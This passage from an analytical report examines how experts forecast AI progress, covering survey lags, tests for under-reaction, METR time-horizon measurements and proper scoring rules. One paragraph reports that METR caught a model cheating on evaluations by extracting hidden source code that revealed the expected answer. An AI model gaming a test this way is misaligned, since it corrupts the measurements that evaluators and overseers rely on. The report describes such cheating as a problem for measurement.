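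It's hard to say whether a rise of 0.20 is large. The levels aren't equal steps, since their labels go from a decade to a century to a millennium. If each level is about ten times as important as the one below, a rise of 0.20 multiplies AI's expected importance by 10^0.20, or about 1.6, and a rise of 0.39 multiplies it by about 2.5. But panellists judged the levels by their labels and examples, and nobody can measure whether agriculture mattered ten times as much as electricity.

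Individual answers changed more than the averages did. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the small surplus of rises moved the average. Some of the changes may not reflect any change of view, because people who can't remember what they answered nine months earlier will often give a somewhat different answer to the same question. This inconsistency should produce about as many falls as rises.

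In the eighth wave, FRI also asked when most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

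FRI's date of 2050 isn't comparable with the 2042 date in the ESPAI series, so the gap doesn't show that experts' expectations moved eight years later. FRI asked different people about a future vote, and used a different definition that leaves out physical work. Its date also assumes that the event happens this century. Under that assumption, the experts' median answers give a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. If the 20% chance of no such vote before 2100 is included, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

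### A forecast that moved later

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public site where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time, was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in April 2027. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028.

The passing of time could account for eleven of the 16 months by which the Metaculus forecast moved later, so forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI by only five months. Suppose someone believes that an event is equally likely to happen in any month from now on, and that it will probably take about 20 months. If eleven months pass and it hasn't happened, they should still expect to wait about 20 months, so their date moves eleven months later. On Metaculus, the forecast wait rose from 20 months to 25.

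The question's criteria may explain part of the change in Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI". They require a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, so one test that AI still fails can delay the date even while AI improves quickly at everything else. The forecasters may also have changed, since Metaculus doesn't keep a fixed panel.

During roughly the same months, the LEAP panel raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040. The two changes are compatible, because AI could become more important to society without any company entering a system for those particular tests. A later date also does not mean that the forecasters had been too optimistic about AI in general. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters apart from the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

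## How to measure the lag between opinion and technical progress

An AI system can improve long before a survey shows that experts have noticed. Sometimes the experts are slow to change their minds, but the delay can also arise because companies keep results secret, survey organisers use old mailing lists and questionnaires, or research teams take years to publish. Measuring opinion lag requires separating these causes, because only the first reflects the experts' judgement.

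### Where the delay comes from

Experts can't react to results they haven't seen. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own capability index. The acceleration came from unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the evidence wasn't public, so an outside expert who missed the acceleration in September 2026 wasn't necessarily being stubborn.

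Experts also need time to revise their beliefs after seeing the evidence. Some revised theirs within weeks of METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. But the magazine chose some of the most alarmed people in the field, so these examples don't show how quickly a typical expert's beliefs changed.

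The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress in public. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). This is decent evidence that people revised their views slowly, but a company may have commercial reasons to exaggerate its progress, so waiting for an outside check could also be sensible.

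An old mailing list can add to the delay. For the December 2024 round of the ESPAI, AI Impacts invited people who had published at its six venues in 2023, so a doctoral student whose first paper appeared in 2024 wasn't invited. If newcomers and staff at frontier companies, who are under-represented, know more about recent systems, a survey that misses them will record changes late, even if everyone on the list keeps up.

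AI Impacts uses fixed questions to keep its survey rounds comparable, but this can also delay when new opinions appear in the results. Respondents can't record their views on something the questionnaire doesn't mention, such as how often AI agents break out of test environments. The team can add a question, but it won't have earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

The wait for publication adds a final lag, which for the latest ESPAI ran from December 2024 to September 2026. Over those 21 months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, rose from about 143 to 167. Naam cites a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 24 points is almost five doublings, so the best models could complete tasks about 28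 times as long. The rule comes from models METR has tested and may not hold for newer ones. Even so, anyone who took the 2042 date for HLMI as current opinion in September 2026 was relying on answers that predated all of this progress.

The team didn't plan such a long wait. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asking other forum users for newer surveys. Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they came out more than a year later. Other organisers have published much faster.

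| Survey | Last answers | Results published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 5 January 2024 (preprint) | 10 weeks |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | About 21 months |
| GRPS, 2026 edition | 22 September 2025 | January 2026 | About 4 months |
| 2026 Delphi study | November 2025 | June 2026 | About 7 months |
| LEAP, eighth wave | 11 May 2026 | June 2026 | About a month |
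| Cybernews poll | 9 October 2026 | Late October 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks |

The poll by the technology news site Cybernews was quick, but its sample was much smaller. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers.

Publication delay is the easiest part of the lag to correct for, because readers can date the answers to when respondents gave them. Finding out whether respondents revised their beliefs too slowly is much harder.

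### Why a rational forecast shouldn't drift

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030, but fully expects to say 40% next year. If they already know the evidence will justify 40%, they should say 40% now.

More formally, let *p*ₜ be a rational forecaster's probability at time *t* for an event with a fixed definition and deadline. The average value they expect their next probability to take must equal the current one:

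E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | what they know at time *t*] = *p*ₜ

Their forecast can still move, and it can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. A forecaster at 20% might be waiting for a new model's test results. They think there is a one-in-four chance of a good result, which would raise their forecast to 50%, and a three-in-four chance of a poor one, which would lower it to 10%. Their expected forecast after the results is (0.25 × 50%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 20%. They will probably revise downwards, but an upward revision would be three times as large.

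If experts keep raising their probabilities across many different questions, they have probably been under-reacting to new evidence. They revise their estimates by too little when the evidence appears and make up the difference later, which makes their next revision predictable.

The rule applies to probabilities, but most of the best-known AI forecasts are median dates, which can drift predictably even if the forecaster is perfectly rational. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that HLMI arrives in 2040 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2080, and an experiment next year will show which is right. Their median date today is 2080. After the experiment, it has a 45% chance of being 2040 and a 55% chance of still being 2080, so on average they should expect it to move 18 years earlier. Their probability of HLMI by 2040 doesn't drift this way, because it is 45% now and has a 45% chance of rising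 to 100% and a 55% chance of falling to 0%, which averages 45%.

The rule would also hold for the mean date because, like a probability, it is an expected value. But answers of "never" make the mean useless for the ESPAI. Researchers who want to test for under-reaction should therefore track the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, such as 2060, instead of the year when the probability reaches 50%.

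One run of revisions in the same direction proves little, even when the forecasts are probabilities. If the event happens, a perfect forecaster who started at 20% must climb to 100%, so in hindsight their revisions will look biased upwards. To detect a real bias, we would also need the questions on which the event didn't happen. People are more likely to study expert opinion about a technology that surprised everyone than about one that stalled, so we risk looking only at cases where forecasts rose.

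The ESPAI series is also very short. The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier in all three intervals between rounds, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four. Adding more questions from the same survey helps less than you might expect, because one surprise, such as ChatGPT, can move the answers to dozens of questions at once.

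### Two tests for under-reaction

Economists have developed better tests than counting revisions. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko set out one of them in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), where they compared each revision with the error that remained after it:

outcome − *F*₂ = *a* + *b*(*F*₂ − *F*₁) + *e*

*F*₁ is a group's average forecast, *F*₂ is its later average forecast of the same quantity, *a* is a constant and *e* is the part of the error that the revision doesn't explain. If the group makes full use of new information, the revision can't predict the remaining error, so *b* is zero. A positive *b* means that when forecasters raised their estimates, they should usually have raised them further. A negative *b* suggests that they revised too far.

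For example, suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score of 40%, revises this to 50%, and the score turns out to be 70%. The revision was 10 points and the remaining error is 20. If this pattern held across many questions, *b* would be 2. In one version of the theory, a share *s* of the forecasters don't update between surveys, and *b* equals *s*/(1 − *s*). A *b* of 2 then means two-thirds of them didn't update. This fits the example, where the panel moved only a third of the way from its first forecast to the outcome.

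A positive *b* can occur even if every expert is rational. If each expert has a different piece of unreliable evidence, each is right to move only part of the way towards it, because it could be misleading. But averaging across the group partly cancels the errors in the evidence, so the average forecast should have moved further than any one expert had reason to. This kind of lag comes from experts not sharing what they know, and a Delphi panel might reduce it.

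Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test of probabilities in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a forecaster's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, the two sides of this equation are equal on average:

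Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*_T(1 − *p*_T)

The left side is the total movement, and the right side is the fall in uncertainty between the first forecast and the last. Movement greater than the fall in uncertainty suggests over-reaction, and less movement suggests under-reaction.

A forecaster who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16. If they then learn the outcome in one step, one time in five they jump to 100%, a movement of 0.64, and four times in five they drop to 0%, a movement of 0.04. The average movement is 0.16, equal to the fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who climbs from 20% to 100% in eight steps of ten points has a total movement of only 0.08. If many of their forecasts followed slow paths like this one, they would fail the test.

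This test has a big advantage for AI, because the equation holds between any two dates and doesn't require an outcome. Researchers could apply it to HLMI forecasts today, whereas the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression requires the date HLMI arrived.

Four ESPAI rounds are still far too few for either test. They provide only three revisions, and for HLMI there are no known errors to compare them with. Even if the errors were known, a regression with three points and two unknowns, *a* and *b*, would have little power, because *b* would have to be almost 13 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

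The Augenblick–Rabin test also reveals little about the largest revision in the series. In 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 the figure was at least about 56%. The movement is 0.06², or 0.0036, and uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.2464. The two are always equal for a single revision that starts at exactly 50%, so such a revision passes the test whatever its size. AI Impacts also draws a new sample for each survey, while both tests assume that the same forecasters are revising their views. LEAP avoids that problem, and many of its questions resolve within a few years.

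### The LEAP forecast of time horizons

In the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours.

The experts' forecast implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between 20 April and the end of the year. That is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings, which works out to one doubling every 216 days. This is close to the old trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

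Progress had sped up by the time the panel answered. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had noted a possible acceleration since 2024, and in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the results for some recent models by up to 20%. More recently, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported a doubling time of four months.

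| Source of the forecast | Doubling time | Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 255 days | 3 hours |
| Median expert | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 209 days | 3.5 hours |
| Four-month doubling from 20 April | 122 days | 6.4 hours |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert's year-end forecast was only 18 minutes above that record, with more than seven months left in the year. Naam puts the same model at about 4 hours, which would already exceed the forecast.

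Part of this lag came from the measurement, not the panel. METR had tested the model in March, so the 1.5-hour starting point was out of date when FRI sent it to panellists. Anyone who answered in the first 18 days of the three-week survey did not know the new result.

The experts' longer-term answer also looks slow. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. If the 216-day doubling time implied by their year-end forecast continued, a model would reach eight hours by about September 2027. With a four-month doubling time, it would do so by February 2027. The experts therefore seem to have expected progress to slow considerably. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037.

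This suggests under-reaction, but the evidence comes from one benchmark in one year. New models can also raise the record in large jumps, so an early release can make a forecast look badly wrong within a fortnight. It would help to know how much probability each panellist had given to results above six hours. An expert with a median of 3.4 hours who gave a 20% chance to six hours or more would have had much less to learn from the new result than one who considered six hours impossible.

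### Where the measure stands now

METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

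Naam's comparison of benchmark estimates with companies' internal data gives a rough idea of where 80% time horizons might be. His estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. If METR's own tests gave similar figures, the LEAP experts' forecast would be much too low, and even the four-month trend might be slightly slow. But his estimates are extrapolated from a different index, so they can't settle a question about METR's measurements.

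The measurements depend on a statistical model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each AI model around eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve linking the probability of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. With this kind of curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is *h*/4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, an AI model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours.

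The same number of doublings in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

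This is a partial defence of the LEAP experts. If some of the rapid growth came from models crossing the easy stretch, forecasters had reason to expect slower doublings afterwards. But the year-end forecasts are all above an hour, where Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily, and the record still roughly doubled in May.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR said the measured time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats these attempts, so two reasonable scoring rules could give very different results for the same model.

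Time horizons can also be measured reliably only up to a limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Adding longer tasks raises the limit but can also change the scores of old models. When METR changed its tasks in January, the estimates for 14 models shifted somewhat, mostly within their earlier margins of error. Such a shift could make a forecaster who predicted a score on the old tasks look more or less accurate, even if the technology hadn't changed.

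### Predicting what AI can already do

Some experts have predicted that AI would take years to do something it did within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which language models had gained particular abilities. They also said when they expected models to gain those abilities.

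In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or AI models can troubleshoot virology experiments. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% in this scenario. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025, months after the survey, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

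The institute presented this under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities", which is slightly misleading. The experts had made a forecast that was wrong by at least five years. They hadn't overlooked a published result, because o3's score came out after they answered. OpenAI may well have been testing the model at the time, but the experts couldn't have known its score.

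Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the o3 result should raise the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, after August 2025, about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys asked different groups of people and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but it gives no sign that the risk estimate had risen towards 1.5% once AI had passed the test.

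The 2022 ESPAI may contain similar cases. One reader of the data claimed informally that ChatGPT reached, within months, several milestones that respondents had placed about five years away, and that AI had clearly reached at least one such milestone before AI Impacts released the results. To check this, someone would have to compare the exact wording of each milestone with what public systems could do on the day each person answered. A milestone that AI reached between the answers and their release would show only that publication took time.

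Even a confirmed case could partly result from the survey's gamma curves. They start at 0% on the day of the survey, so they can't represent a milestone that AI has already reached, and their 50% date is always in the future. A respondent who knew that AI had reached a milestone could answer "0 years", but if a survey asked when AI would be able to do something, many people would probably assume that it couldn't yet. AI Impacts could fix this by adding a box for "already possible", which would also show how many respondents had missed recent results.

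### When slow revision is right

Slow revision is reasonable if benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. In Parry and colleagues' survey, for example, forecasters predicted the results of an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

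AI matched leading virologists on a written test, but access to language models gave novices no measurable advantage in a laboratory trial. Anyone who had raised their estimate of the danger fivefold because of the test would have had good reason to lower it after the trial.

The trial also shows how researchers can separate the time forecasters take to notice a result from the time they take to revise their beliefs. Three months after the first survey, FRI told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 30 who kept their estimates did so knowing the results. They may have been stubborn, or may have thought that a trial with novices and mid-2025 models was weak evidence about an outbreak in 2028.

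Naam makes a similar argument about AI research. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own work, he estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

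Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps to about three and four times, which is still large. Staff also choose which tasks to give to AI, and may hand over harder ones as the models improve. If so, the internal figures would understate progress. Naam already adjusted OpenAI's published figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

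METR's newer tests support him on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An expert who thinks HLMI depends on this kind of work could reasonably see another doubling in coding tasks and hardly change their predicted date.

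This defence doesn't work for every forecast. The LEAP panel forecast a score on METR's benchmark, and the biosecurity experts forecast when AI would match virologists on a test. Even if neither score means much in practice, a forecaster who expected a score years later than AI reached it was still wrong. The defence is much stronger for HLMI and for the risk of an epidemic, where a benchmark is only indirect evidence of the outcome.

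## How a forecast is scored once the outcome is known

To find out whether experts were right, and not just prompt, somebody has to turn each forecast and its outcome into a number.

### From a question to a score

A judge first determines the outcome using the resolution criterion that the organisers fixed in advance. A formula called a scoring rule then converts each forecast and the outcome into a penalty. The organisers average the penalties over many questions and compare the result with a baseline, such as the penalty for answering 50% every time.

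Small differences in the criterion can change the answer. Forecasters have asked in several ways when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. Because the medals go to students, somebody has to decide whether an AI system with a gold-level score has won one. The prediction market Kalshi ran a question called *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, whose rules required a win before 1 January 2026 and named two outside bodies to verify it. Metaculus asked when an *open-source* AI would win gold. That question was still open in November 2025, four months after AI systems had reached gold level, and its forecasters expected an answer in August 2026.

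### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

For a single yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a proper scoring rule as one under which no other answer has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a higher expected penalty.

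Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, their expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 10%.

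Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%, so they would do best to claim the event is impossible.

Improper scoring rules can badly distort real evaluations. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, used 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts from the Pacific Northwest, each containing predictions from five runs of a weather model. The average of the five predictions missed by about 1.55 times as much as the spread between them suggested. Gneiting and Raftery drew a bell curve around each average and looked for the width that scored best. Under four proper rules, the best-scoring curves were 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as the spread. Under two improper rules, they were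 only 2% and 5% as wide as the spread, so a forecaster who wanted to win would have claimed to be almost certain.

### Logarithms and percentiles

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 50% to the outcome gets a penalty of 0.69, and someone who gave 1% gets 4.6. The penalty for giving 0% is infinite, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

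*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if events are independent, the sum of a forecaster's logarithmic penalties corresponds to the probability the forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. For example, a forecaster who gave 50% and 20% to two outcomes gave 10% to the pair, and −ln(0.5) − ln(0.2) equals −ln(0.1).

LEAP participants often forecast a quantity by giving percentiles, which require a different formula. If *r* is the stated percentile, *α* is its level (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and *x* is the actual value, the pinball loss is

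*α*(*x* − *r*) if *x* is above *r*
(1 − *α*)(*r* − *x*) if *x* is below *r*

For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the penalty per unit of error is nine times as large when the actual value is above the forecast as when it is below. This encourages the forecaster to give a number they think the actual value has a 10% chance of exceeding. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a family of rules including this one is proper.

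At the 50th percentile, the loss is half the distance between forecast and outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives an example from the XPT, where the median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The actual cost was $7.50, so the losses are $1.50 and $2.00 per kilogram. FRI has to put these losses on a common scale before averaging them with losses measured in other units, such as those on a question about benchmark scores.

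### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The XPT also asked when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Participants answered between June and October 2022, and AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The experts as a group had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters as a group 2.3%. The table shows the penalties for these forecasts, and what they would have been if AI had not reached gold level.

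| | Experts (8.6%) | Superforecasters (2.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score after gold | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic penalty after gold | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic penalty if AI had failed | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The experts score better under both rules. The superforecasters' Brier score is 14% higher than the experts', and their logarithmic penalty is 54% higher. The Brier gap is smaller because both groups' scores are close to the worst possible, while the logarithmic penalty also reflects that the experts gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

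Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true chance of gold had been 5%, and we could repeat 2022 to 2025 thousands of times. The superforecasters would have the better average Brier score, because their 2.3% is closer to 5% than the experts' 8.6%. But the experts would have the better average logarithmic score, because that rule penalises very low probabilities more heavily when the event happens. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they know the results.

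One event can't show that either group was badly calibrated, because calibration is about long-run frequencies. A forecaster who says 2.3% expects such events to happen about one time in 43. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 43 independent forecasts of 2.3% would still have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen.

Suppose a reader had thought the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% equally plausible, and that one of them had to be correct. After the gold medal, the experts' figure is 3.7 times as likely to be the correct one (8.6 divided by 2.3). This is a modest reason to trust the experts more on this question, but a poor basis for ranking the two groups in general.

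### What to compare a score with

Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the experts' median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks a Brier score of 0.19. It compares this with the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%, and the average of 0.33 from choosing probabilities at random.

A harder baseline to beat is the share of events that happened. Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, or 31%. Someone who answered 31% for every milestone would have received a penalty of 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21. The experts' penalty is 12% lower than that, compared with 24% lower than the penalty for always answering 50%. The comparison with the 31% baseline is slightly unfair to the experts, since nobody knew in 2016 what the share would be.

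Metaculus faced a similar dispute over its own AI questions. A critic had described its performance on yes-or-no questions as "near chance", and Metaculus replied that a Brier score of 0.207 is much better than a coin flip. It is better than the 0.25 scored by answering 50% every time, but if 30% of the questions had resolved as yes, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Without knowing what share of the questions resolved as yes, a reader can't tell whether 0.207 reflects much skill.

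Levermore also tested whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. He randomly reassigned their forecasts among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. The reassignment kept the same set of forecast dates and removed only the experts' knowledge of individual tasks.

For forecasts of quantities, FRI used two simple algorithms as baselines. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the recent trend, as the four-month doubling time does for LEAP's time-horizon question. Individual XPT participants did not beat either algorithm on the questions that have resolved. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or variables that move slowly.

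A baseline is only fair if it covers the same questions as the forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery point out that weather is more predictable in some seasons and places than in others, so a forecaster can get a better average score just by working where the weather is easier to predict. Similarly, someone who forecasts only whether AI will cause a catastrophe next month will probably have an excellent Brier score.

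### Benchmarks that rise together

Thirty forecasts about AI may contain much less information than thirty forecasts about unrelated things, because an AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Even for benchmarks from different categories the median was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for those from the same category. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single underlying factor explains 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks.

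If *n* questions all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent questions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 4/3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

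In the XPT, the Olympiad was one of four AI results that surprised both groups. If the four were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities. The experts would then have given the full set of results a chance of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But one cause, faster progress in language models than anyone expected, may have produced all four. If we count the four results as 1.3 independent questions and scale down the difference between the groups' total logarithmic penalties to match, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. This correction is crude, but it shows that the other three results might add little evidence.

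The figure of 0.7 is also only a rough guide. It describes how similarly benchmarks rank AI models, but scoring depends on whether forecast errors occur together. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises its correlations, because newer models beat older ones on almost everything. Forecasters already expect some of that improvement, so their errors could be less correlated than the scores. Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities benchmarks measure. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 44 benchmarks that found eight factors instead of one.

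The best remedy is to ask about largely unrelated topics. The XPT's resolved questions included hydrogen costs and carbon capture, which a breakthrough in language models could hardly have affected by 2024.

### Questions that resolve early

A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes in 2026, but it usually can't resolve as no until 2030. A score based only on questions resolved before then will therefore include too large a share of events that happened. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that this makes even perfect forecasts look too low.

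Suppose 1,000 events each have a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and a forecaster gives exactly 10% for each. If the risk is constant, about 21 of the events will have happened after two years, and the other 979 questions will still be open. A researcher who looks only at the resolved questions at that point will find 21 events that were each given a 10% chance and all happened, and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster was very inaccurate.

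The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, of which only 35 (1.7%) had deadlines after the data were collected. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Other collections may contain a much larger share of early results, especially when they cover a fast-moving technology.

Many AI questions are open to this bias. A Metaculus question about AI winning gold at the informatics olympiad (qumeric, 2022) could have stayed open until the end of 2079, but Metaculus resolved it in February 2025. In the XPT, forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold in mathematics. If AI had failed in 2025, such a question would normally have stayed open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit yet for their low probability.

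Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is already known. This discards real results, sometimes the most interesting ones. A better solution is to ask at the start for a probability for each year. Researchers can then score the forecasts for the period up to 2025, whether or not the event happened, provided they choose the cut-off date without looking at the results.

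*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that sorting questions by how long they took to resolve causes the same problem. The group that resolved quickly will contain more events that came sooner than people expected, so even honest forecasts for it will look too cautious.

People make a similar mistake in public debate when they judge forecasters only on dramatic events. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always predicted a value 2.5 units higher than the ideal forecaster did. Across all outcomes, the average squared error was 6.96 for the extremist and 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. In the same way, someone who always predicts an AI breakthrough will look like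 an excellent forecaster if people check only the cases where a breakthrough happened.

### Vague milestones and revised tests

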